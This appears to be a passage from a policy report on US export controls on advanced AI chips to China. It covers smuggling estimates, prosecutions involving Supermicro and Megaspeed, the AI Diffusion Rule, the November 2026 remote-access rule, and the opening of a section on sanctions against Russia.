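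The 30-day review may be weak. To stop an arms sale, Congress has to pass a resolution that the president can veto, and it has never blocked a sale that way. If the chip review works similarly, its main effect would be publicity. That could still matter, since it took nearly a year for the public to learn how many chips BIS had approved. Companies might also be more cautious about asking for 445,000 chips for one customer if Congress would see the application before the chips shipped.

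Nvidia now has less to lose from such a law than when it fought the GAIN AI Act. It has told investors to expect no revenue from China. American satellite makers likewise had little business with China left by the time Congress wrote the ban on satellite exports to China into the 2013 law.

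## Smuggled AI chips

Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's best chips legally could buy them from smugglers. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. (A chip twice as fast as Nvidia's H100 counts as two H100-equivalents.) The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the high end smuggled chips would supply most of China's total. The estimate leaves out chips that Chinese customers rent abroad, which is generally legal.

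### Counting from both ends

A smuggled chip has to be diverted from legal trade and then sold to a buyer in China. Epoch estimated the flow out of legal trade and the flow to buyers in China separately, expecting them to be about equal. For each, it ran a simulation that calculates the total many times, each time picking a random value for every uncertain number. The spread of the totals shows how uncertain the estimate is.

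The first estimate starts from chips that left legal supply.

1. Epoch collected twelve allegations from indictments and press investigations covering 2024 and 2025. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents.
2. It reduced that figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never reached China.
3. It divided the result by the share of smuggling that it thinks investigators and reporters detect.

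This gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The second estimate is possible because selling these chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops a month later. Epoch multiplied the number of dealers by the chips each sells in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. It assumed 38 to 150 dealers in 2024, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips. Multiplying the low figures gives fewer than 8,000 chips and multiplying the high ones gives 1.8 million, so knowing the number of dealers does little to narrow the estimate. Epoch's median estimate for both years is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

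Epoch then averaged the random draws from the two simulations, giving more weight to the first. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the second because both simulations produce some very high totals, which pull up the averages.

Averaging also narrowed the range, putting its lower end at 290,000, which is higher than the lower end of either estimate. Narrowing the range is justified only if the two estimates' errors are independent, but the estimates rely partly on the same press investigations. Epoch also says that the servers on sale in China in mid-2025 may overlap with those in the largest indictment. The true uncertainty is therefore probably somewhat wider than the published range.

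### The detection rate

Most of the range comes from the assumption about what share of smuggling investigators and reporters find. If 150,000 H100-equivalents of the alleged total really reached China, the true total would be 600,000 if they find 25 percent of all smuggling, 1.5 million if they find 10 percent, and less than 190,000 if they find 80 percent.

Epoch chose a median detection rate of about 25 percent for smuggled chips. Its main text gives a range of 10 to 80 percent, though a footnote says 10 to 60. It had no direct evidence on chips, so it based the estimate on research into tax evasion, where the detection rate is about 25 percent, and corporate fraud, where it is about 33 percent. It expects a higher rate than for some other illegal trades because catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier shipments.

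The comparison with fraud is also shaky because two of the twelve allegations, about Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for 89 percent of the alleged computing power. One undiscovered operation of that size would matter more than hundreds of small dealers, and an average rate for fraud is little help in judging whether such an operation exists.

Two earlier estimates are lower but well within Epoch's range. Grunewald and Fist made one for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Aqib Zakaria made the other for ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

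| Estimate (H100-equivalents) | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| ChinaTalk | Used the CNAS figure | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The three estimates are closer on the number of chips. ChinaTalk's total is 378,000 and Epoch's is 466,000, but Epoch assumes that more of them were new and powerful models. Their agreement doesn't strongly confirm the count, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch took its dealer numbers and most of its sales volumes from CNAS.

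Trade and procurement records offer a more independent check. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026, as part of larger contracts. The shipments were worth only $13.4 million, because C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named. The records are good evidence that smuggled chips reach Chinese institutions, many of them with links to the defence industry, but they give little indication of the total number smuggled.

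### The Supermicro servers

Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a California company, builds servers around Nvidia chips. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, one of its co-founders; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the men had a company in South-East Asia order servers as if for its own use, and the servers then went to China. False documents allegedly persuaded Supermicro's compliance staff that the buyer was the final user.

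According to the March announcement, the South-East Asian company bought $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, a figure often quoted as the amount smuggled. Prosecutors put a value on only part of what went to China, at least $510 million of servers between late April and mid-May 2025. But they also allege that the company had no room for such quantities and that most of the servers it ordered at the defendants' direction ended up in China. Epoch allowed for a smuggled total of between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion.

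The men allegedly deceived inspectors with thousands of non-working copies of the servers. They put these dummies in a rented warehouse for an audit by Supermicro in August 2025 and later reused some for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing the dummies.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, and Chang is a fugitive, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, which blames "three rogue individuals".

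### Megaspeed's missing chips

Megaspeed is a cloud company in Singapore and reportedly the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in South-East Asia. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, by November 2025. Nvidia took an inventory of Megaspeed's sites and found the equivalent of about 86,000. The other 50,000 or so might be in China, but the inventory doesn't show where they went, and Epoch thought it possible that none of them had reached China.

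The authorities were slow to act on their suspicions. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (2026), Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 but did not ask Nvidia for its sales records until May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June, and Supermicro says it had stopped four months earlier. Also in June, American agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed in person.

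Singapore had begun its own investigation in February 2025 into suspected false declarations about servers exported to Malaysia. A year later, its police found not enough evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offence, but warned her for giving inaccurate information about her role, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Megaspeed says it obeys the law and has hired an American law firm to count all its chips.

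On 8 December 2026 prosecutors connected Megaspeed to the Supermicro case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced charges against Shuwei Shao, a Chinese businessman, for allegedly conspiring with Liaw and Chang to divert servers to China, partly for Megaspeed and its customers. Shao allegedly used his own companies to hide who the orders were for. One of those companies develops parts for Chinese missiles and radar, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Shao is a fugitive, and prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed.

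The new indictment casts doubt on Epoch's count. In April, Epoch treated the two cases as separate because press reports suggested that Megaspeed bought its hardware from Nvidia and another server maker. If both allegations involve some of the same servers, Epoch counted those servers twice. If Shao's companies kept the orders out of Megaspeed's import records, there is no double counting, and Megaspeed may have handled more chips than previously thought.

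### EarthMade Computer

On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of EarthMade Computer, a small technology company near Los Angeles. A three-count indictment alleges that he used false paperwork and shipments through other countries to send more than $300 million of servers to China (U.S. Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer*, 2026). EarthMade allegedly received more than $176 million from two shipping companies in Malaysia in ten months of 2024 (Kovar, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, 2026).

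One alleged order was for 27 servers costing about $7.6 million in total, or $281,000 each. At that price, $300 million would buy nearly 1,100 servers. Such servers usually hold eight chips, so the whole scheme would have involved roughly 8,500 chips. That is about a tenth as many as Epoch attributes to the Supermicro case.

The alleged scheme to evade the October 2022 chip controls began in 2023, at most fifteen months after they were introduced. The arrest came about two years after the last alleged shipments, and Epoch's list did not include the case in April 2026, so other schemes from 2024 and 2025 may well come to light in the next few years.

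### The inquiry that Commerce paused

In August 2025, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the Commerce agents who were investigating Megaspeed. He wrote that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them about the case. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays this account from the New York Times. The agents refused to meet Nvidia and forwarded the emails to Kessler. Some officials thought the contact broke procedure and might taint the case, and the Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work.

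After Nvidia's lawyer called Kessler, the investigators were also told to clear any contact with Nvidia through Kessler, according to YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026). Commerce has not said who gave the instruction.

The department says it acted "strictly by the book". A Commerce official told the New York Times that Kessler had replied to the agents in similar terms. The joint statement of November 2026 says that the Justice Department took the lead after the June 2025 inspection, but does not mention the emails or a pause. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) notes that most of the critical account comes from unnamed officials.

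These events may have an innocent explanation. The Justice Department prosecutes export crimes, and protecting a case from a procedural challenge is a good reason to take it over. The December indictment came from an investigation that had been running for more than a year, so nobody suppressed the case. Even so, if the reports are right, a company whose sales records were evidence was able to reach the investigators' boss, and the investigators then had less freedom to question it. Enforcement can therefore weaken while the export rules stay the same, as they did here, and an outsider reading the regulations would not notice.

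Nvidia's lawyer, Teter, testified on 2 December 2026 that a senior Commerce Department official had asked him to help work out the terms on which Chinese companies could buy advanced chips. He sent a draft to prospective buyers and added their changes, according to *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026). Officials who depend on a company for advice may find it harder to investigate its customers.

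BIS could also have put Megaspeed on the Entity List without a conviction, but it had not done so by 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026). Investigators sometimes avoid listing a company so as not to alert it, but American agents had interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive seventeen months earlier.

### Did banning the H20 increase smuggling?

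A broader ban leaves buyers with fewer legal choices, so it should make smuggling more profitable. The United States barred sales of Nvidia's H20 for three months in 2025, which looks like a natural test of this idea. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought more than $1 billion of AI chips into China between April and July.

That figure alone does not show an increase, because nobody has a comparable one for the months before. Epoch converts it to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents. Its estimate for all of 2025 averages 120,000 per quarter, so the reported sales would fit easily within an average quarter. Epoch's quarterly model cannot show whether sales rose either, because Epoch assumed that the largest dealers sold more during the ban.

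New chips are a strong rival explanation. In those months, Chinese buyers most wanted Nvidia's B200, a new chip that the 2023 limits already covered. Prosecutors say the diversion of B200s in the Supermicro case began in April 2025. Epoch estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by two-thirds between 2024 and 2025, while their total computing power tripled because the average chip was much more powerful. Demand for AI computing was also growing everywhere, regardless of the H20 ban.

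Smugglers had another reason to hurry that spring. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025 with a worldwide chip rule that would have made it harder to buy large numbers of chips in South-East Asia. The $510 million of Supermicro shipments took place in the weeks before that date.

The best evidence that the ban mattered is that demand on the grey market seemed to fall after Washington allowed the H20 again in July. It is unknown whether demand recovered once China discouraged H20 imports. The ban probably added to smuggling, but it can't account for all of the $1 billion.

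Even if it were, smuggling would have replaced only part of what the ban removed. The H20s that Nvidia sold in the quarter when the restriction began were equivalent to about 57,000 H100s in processing power. The smuggled chips would have replaced about three-quarters of that processing power, but only about a tenth of the H20s' memory bandwidth, which matters most for running models. A broader ban can therefore leave the target with less computing capacity even if it increases smuggling.

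Restricting more types of chip for China increases the demand for smuggling, whereas requiring licences for chips sent to neighbouring countries reduces the supply. Smugglers used front companies in countries such as Malaysia because those companies could usually buy advanced chips without a licence. The US Commerce Department now requires a licence for advanced chips going to five countries, with an exception for US-headquartered businesses, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

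### A small agency and a large trade

BIS polices exports of every controlled technology to the whole world. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, complained that its budget was about $200 million, which she compared to the cost of a few fighter jets. The South-East Asian company in the Supermicro case allegedly bought servers worth more than twelve times that budget. In *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, Dennis (2026) compares four federal cases that followed much the same route and makes the same complaint about the imbalance.

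Enforcement has become more active. The joint statement reports seventeen defendants in six semiconductor smuggling investigations under the second Trump administration, and says that fines across all export control cases are eighteen times higher than under Biden. These figures measure effort, and would rise if BIS caught a larger share of smugglers or if there were more smuggling to catch.

The price of smuggled chips may be a better guide to how well enforcement is working. In one case on Epoch's list, chips that cost $50 million sold in China for $103 million. In another, chips that cost $180 million sold for $230 million, a premium of about $10,000 per chip. If enforcement improved and demand stayed the same, the premium should rise. So far it has been large enough to attract smugglers despite a maximum prison sentence of 20 years, partly because many of them live where American police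 can't arrest them.

### Checking papers, buildings and chips

Documents are the easiest evidence to check, but also the easiest to fake. Prosecutors allege false statements about the final user in both the Supermicro and EarthMade cases. Exporters could ask for evidence that is harder to fake, such as proof of an electricity supply. Epoch estimates that the Supermicro case involved about 80,000 chips. Including their servers, these would use well over a kilowatt each, so a genuine buyer would need more than 80 megawatts, enough for a small city. A company with one rented warehouse would struggle to show that it had such a supply.

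Site visits are better, but inspectors have to know what they are looking at. The dummy servers were meant to fool people who would count boxes and read labels. An inspector who had some of them switched on would have found out they were fake. A visit also shows only what is there that day. According to press reports that Epoch cites, Nvidia inspected a $120 million installation that a broker had arranged for a Chinese appliance company, but its staff went to make sure the equipment was properly installed. BIS needs the host government's consent for its own visits. Teter said he knew of no checks by Nvidia inside China on where H200s had ended up, even those sold there legally.

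**Location checks** would use a chip's own replies to estimate where it is. A trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. A dummy server couldn't send a valid reply because it wouldn't have the key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the signal can't have travelled more than 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 500 kilometres of the computer. If the computer were in Singapore and the chip were really in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, the reply would take at least 26 milliseconds.

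The method can show that a chip is near the trusted computer, but not that it is far away, because a busy network also causes delays. It is too coarse for places near the border, since a circle of 500 kilometres around Hanoi includes a good deal of southern China. It also fails if someone extracts the secret key from the chip. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip from the internet. The missed checks should then raise an alarm, but the owner could claim that the chip was broken or in storage, and an official would still have to check in person.

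The Chip Security Act would make some form of location verification compulsory. The version introduced in Congress in May 2025 gave the Commerce Department six months to require it on advanced chips before export. Companies would also have to tell BIS if they had credible information that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip. The act is now part of the annual defence bill awaiting a vote in Congress.

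If it passes, it will probably help mainly with detection. It would have helped show whether Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips were in Malaysia, in a warehouse or in China. It would not bring them back, and it would do little about the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have already delivered. It also would not show who was using a chip, so one in a Malaysian data centre would pass every check even if all its work was for a customer in Beijing.

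## From a worldwide chip rule to a rule on remote access

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent any number of advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre. The Biden administration had tried to limit such arrangements in January 2025 by requiring a licence to export AI chips to almost any country. The Trump administration dropped that rule after four months and issued a narrower one on data centres eighteen months later.

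### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, was the broadest chip control the United States has attempted. It placed every country in one of three groups.

| Group | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 allies, such as Japan, Britain and Taiwan | No cap |
| Middle | Most of the world, including India, Poland, Singapore and Saudi Arabia | A cap for each country of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, about 50,000 H100s |
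| Bottom | Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia | Presumption of denial |

(The cap applied to the combined computing power, or TPP, of all the chips.)

Small orders did not count towards a country's cap. A company in the middle group could buy up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) a year without a licence. According to a summary on JD Supra, a legal news site, the buyer had to sign a certification, and BIS had to receive notice before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP (about 200 H100s) or more.

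Large data-centre operators could instead apply for trusted status. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes two kinds. Companies from the United States and certain allies could get a single "universal" authorisation to build data centres anywhere except in arms-embargoed countries. They could put no more than a quarter of their AI computing power outside the top group, and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-group country. Companies from all other countries not under an arms embargo could apply for a more limited "national" status.

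BIS also controlled the weights of the most advanced "closed" models, whose developers do not publish the weights. The control applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who copies a model's weights gets the benefit of the training without needing the chips, so a chip control alone would not have protected these models.

The national caps were a crude answer to two gaps in the earlier rules. Front companies in countries such as Malaysia could buy chips without a licence and smuggle them to China, and honest companies there could buy chips and rent them to Chinese customers. Officials had trouble telling the buyers apart. This would matter less if all the buyers in a country had to share 50,000 H100s, because there would be fewer chips to smuggle or rent.

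Even this rule had a threshold that smugglers could exploit. Sixty front companies, each ordering just under the small-order limit, could have bought about 100,000 H100s a year. That is as much computing power as CNAS estimated smugglers had brought into China in 2024.

### Dropped two days before it applied

Nvidia and Oracle publicly attacked the rule, arguing that it would burden American companies and send their customers to Chinese suppliers. The European Commission objected because 17 of the EU's 27 members were in the middle group. A cloud company could have bought as many chips as it liked for Germany but not for Poland, although both are in the EU's single market.

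On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. It gave much the same reasons as the critics, including that the rule offended countries in the middle group. President Trump was in Saudi Arabia that day and went on to the United Arab Emirates. Both were in the middle group and wanted far more chips than the caps allowed.

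This was political erosion, but most of the pressure came from countries the United States did not want to punish. The 1999 satellite rule also angered allies but lasted fourteen years. One difference is that Congress had written that rule into law, while the Commerce Department could abandon the Diffusion Rule with an announcement.

### Chinese subsidiaries abroad

The announcement had a side effect that BIS may not have intended. Since 17 November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company, wherever it was located, if it or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country. Sales to a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, for example, needed a licence even if the chips would never leave Singapore.

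*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (Wise, Leonard and Young, 2026) explains how this requirement came into doubt. In January 2025 BIS moved the part covering the most powerful chips out of its original section of the regulations and into the new worldwide licensing system. When BIS said four months later that it would not enforce the new system, exporters could not tell whether the older requirement still applied.

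It seems to have gone unenforced for about a year. Chinese subsidiaries abroad bought hundreds of thousands of chips in that time, according to an unconfirmed estimate. If the estimate is right, the confusion may have given Chinese companies computing power on the same scale as smuggling did.

On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance saying that the requirement still applied. It argued that the requirement dated from 2023, and that the promise not to enforce the Diffusion Rule covered only the rule's new provisions. On this view, a company that had sold chips to a Chinese subsidiary without a licence had already broken the law. Wise and colleagues advised companies to consider whether to report themselves.

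Exporters had a reasonable excuse at first, because the requirement was by then part of the rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had said it would not enforce. The excuse became much weaker in January 2026, when BIS wrote, in the rule allowing H200 sales to China, that it was *maintaining* a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned buyers in other countries. This wording implies that sales to those buyers still required licences.

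The guidance did little about chips that had already arrived. Genuine data-centre operators could go on using and servicing them until further notice.

### Renting was legal

A Chinese company that couldn't buy chips abroad could still rent them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this to a January 2009 BIS opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that the agency's regulations didn't cover selling computing time over a network. The customer sends data and gets back results but never receives the machine or a copy of its software, so nothing has been exported.

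That opinion was thirteen years old when the United States first restricted AI chips in 2022, so Chinese companies had a workaround from the first day. However, it took a while for large data centres with spare Nvidia chips to appear in South-East Asia.

The headquarters test applied only to the owner of the chips. Alibaba needed a licence to own restricted chips in Malaysia, but it could rent them from Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company under investigation for smuggling. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, notes that Alibaba also reportedly lent Megaspeed money, with Megaspeed's Malaysian business as collateral. With such a loan, renting the chips differs little in practice from owning them.

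Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimated that smuggled chips made up about a third of the total at the end of 2025, not counting rented chips. Both estimates can be right if Chinese companies rent somewhat less computing power than they have smuggled in, but the estimates are for different dates and both are very uncertain.

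*US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American officials were mapping these rentals by August 2026. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, had prompted them. The scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive came next. *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) relays a Reuters report of 12 November, based on three unnamed people, that Chinese companies were asking data centres to reserve capacity before Washington acted. They had about a week to do so.

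### The rule of November 2026

The new rule took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it, which is unusual for an export control. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls it the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal. The scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than the idea behind it, given the review in August.

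BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) still regulates the chips themselves. Anyone who exports or transfers them needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to supply "a significant volume of computing power" to a company that has its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Some press accounts say the rule treats remote access as an export, which isn't quite accurate.

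If a Malaysian company orders 1,000 H100s and tells the seller that it will rent 800 of them to Tencent, the seller needs a licence. If the company instead rents those 800 to a Malaysian bank for a year and then switches to Tencent, the company needs a licence at that point, though no chip has moved. BIS can require this because American regulations count a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country as a transfer. Officials will consider applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial Tencent would face if it tried to buy the same chips for use in Malaysia.

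"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data centre can supply up to 757 of them to Chinese companies without a licence. For Nvidia's newer B200, at 36,000 TPP each, the maximum is 333. Either number of chips would be a small part of a modern data centre and use roughly a megawatt of power. The limit is less than half of what one company could have bought each year under the Diffusion Rule's exemption for small orders.

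The threshold is low enough to prevent training at the frontier, but a customer with 757 H100s could still train smaller models and run a great deal of inference. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. That training would take about five months on 757 H100s. The same chips would need about ten years, assuming they ran at 40 percent of their top speed, to reach the 10^26 operations at which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights.

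The rule also requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt from this licence requirement if the exporter files reports, which The Next Web's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips through overseas data centres* (2026) describes as monthly. But an American cloud company in Malaysia that supplies more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese customers still comes under the data-centre control.

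Data centres that were already over the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", a threat to cut off their supply of chips. BIS had told them for years that their business was outside its rules, and it seems to have preferred this threat to fining them.

BIS also formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, so a chip made in Taiwan with American tools is still under US jurisdiction wherever it goes.

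### Ways under the threshold

An operator might try to split a large contract among several sites with 757 H100s each. BIS anticipated this and counted the chips in "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data so that they operate as one. Splitting would not help with training anyway, because the chips have to exchange results constantly.

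Inference is different because each user's question is a separate job, so ten sites that never communicate can answer ten times as many questions as one. If the sites belong to ten unconnected operators and the Chinese customer's own software decides where to send each question, it is unclear whether the sites count as linked. The operators might not know about one another. This looks like the largest weakness in the threshold. Buyers in the 1990s did something similar when they assembled clusters from machines that were each under the speed limit.

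It is also unclear whether the limit applies to each customer or to all of a site's Chinese customers combined. BIS refers to "companies" in one part of its introduction and "an entity" in another. If the limit applied to each customer, one data centre could supply ten Chinese companies with 757 H100s each. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating their Chinese customers' computing from everyone else's, which suggests that the firm expects the limit to apply to the combined total.

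A Chinese laboratory could hide behind a reseller in Japan that rents the capacity and passes it on. The rule covers "direct or indirect" access, and data centres must check their customers for Chinese ownership or control, but the licence requirement still depends on what the exporter or operator knew. American regulations count deliberately avoiding the facts as knowledge, so an operator can't protect itself by refusing to ask. However, an operator that asks and is deceived by a convincing lie is not liable. The headquarters test leaves a similar gap, because a company that Chinese engineers found and run from Singapore passes it if the parent company is also Singaporean.

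BIS dealt more thoroughly with hardware loopholes. The usual allowance for small amounts of American content does not apply, so an operator can't avoid the licence requirement by buying a foreign-made server with Nvidia chips inside. The requirement also applies to any later owner of the chips.

However, the control covers only chips above the 2023 performance limits. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below those limits, so a data centre full of H20s would seem to be exempt. BIS also counts TPP and ignores memory bandwidth, which matters most for inference. An operator can get 43 percent more bandwidth for the same TPP by choosing the H200 over the H100.

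BIS also exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks products for shoppers or videos for viewers, reasoning that they do not pose the same threat. But the Chinese companies with the largest recommender systems, such as ByteDance and Alibaba, also develop some of the country's best AI models, and both kinds of work can run on the same chips. A company could rent 10,000 chips for recommendations and train a language model on them at night. The operator would have to monitor its customer's work closely to notice. BIS made a similar mistake in 2023, when it exempted gaming cards according to how the maker marketed them.

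Smugglers can also get around the geographical part. C4ADS traced restricted chips to China through India, which is not one of the five countries. BIS expected smugglers to move, and the commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. BIS also warned governments that tolerate evasion to expect import restrictions or a lower standing in the export control system.

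Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags*, an article for SemiAnalysis, that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The rule applies to exports and to transfers in foreign countries, so it does not cover chips that stay in the United States. The Remote Access Security Act, which has passed the House, would extend export control law to remote access and could close this gap.

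### The first weeks

The rule disrupted business almost immediately. Nanos and colleagues collected press reports that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro had told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks had paused loans for such projects. Goods already in transit could still arrive until 21 December.

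SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of the same article. The count covers less than three weeks, so most of that business may be delayed rather than cancelled, and some of it will return if BIS grants licences. Nanos and colleagues also give a figure of at least $11 billion for 2026, but it comes from trade statistics on servers, so the two figures should not be added together.

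SemiAnalysis also cites the trade statistics as evidence that the five-country licence was necessary. China reports importing 75 times more servers by value from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending to China. Taiwan records where it ships goods, while China records where they were made, so a Taiwanese server shipped through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in China's figures. Many of the servers behind this gap are ordinary ones, which are legal to sell. But those that arrived through Malaysia and Indonesia in 2026 averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests they contained AI chips.

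SemiAnalysis believes that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, and that the largest source is re-export from the United States. The five-country licence would not affect these re-exports. Some of them may be legal, however, because H200s for China had to pass through an American laboratory.

### The case for letting China rent

SemiAnalysis nonetheless opposes broad limits on renting. In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, published four days before BIS released the rule, Patel, O'Laughlin and colleagues (2026) argue that it is better for Chinese laboratories to use American chips abroad than in China, because American companies earn the profits and Washington can watch what the laboratories do and cut them off almost at once. They add that American start-ups rely on the models and software that Chinese laboratories publish.

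The strongest of these arguments is that access to a rented chip can be cut off, which is impossible with a smuggled one. This power matters less once a model has been trained, because the customer can copy the weights home in a few hours and keep them. The claim about monitoring is more doubtful, because US officials would probably not have needed to map the rentals in August 2026 if they had been watching them closely.

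The rule could preserve much of what Patel and colleagues want. Officials can license a rental on condition that the operator reports what the customer does, and they can refuse one that looks military. It is unknown whether they will, and because the threshold is low, they may have to judge a great many ordinary contracts. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to respond by training models in China and running them abroad. This is consistent with the threshold, which is much easier to stay under for inference than for training.

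Lawyers for the industry have narrower concerns. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legal status of past rentals "contestable" and advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, but the rule is already in force.

China's objections may matter more. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). In trade talks with China, the United States agreed to suspend its 50 percent rule on affiliates. The suspension ends on 10 January 2027, five weeks before the deadline for existing data centres, so the two governments could easily end up bargaining over both rules at once.

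## The near-total technology embargo on Russia

The American chip rules for China restrict a few products that a handful of companies make. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, more than thirty governments restricted sales of thousands of products to Russia, including many ordinary ones.

### What the governments banned

The American controls took effect on 24 February 2022, the day of the invasion. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022) required a licence for anything in seven of the ten categories of the Commerce Control List, including electronics, computers, telecommunications and aerospace, and officials would refuse most applications. The rule even covered civil aircraft parts, many of which had not needed a licence before.

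BIS also wrote a foreign direct product rule for the whole of Russia, like the one for Huawei. It exempted 32 countries, including Japan, Britain and every EU member, because their governments had committed to similar controls. The exemption gave other governments a reason to adopt such controls, since their companies would then be regulated by their own officials.

A BIS official, Thea Rozman Kendler, said that Russia's access to cutting-edge American and allied technology "will halt", according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. But the country-wide part of the first rule left out foreign-made goods in EAR99, the residual class that covers low-technology items. In May 2023 BIS extended its controls to every remaining code in the three tariff-schedule chapters that cover machinery, electrical equipment, and optical and medical instruments.

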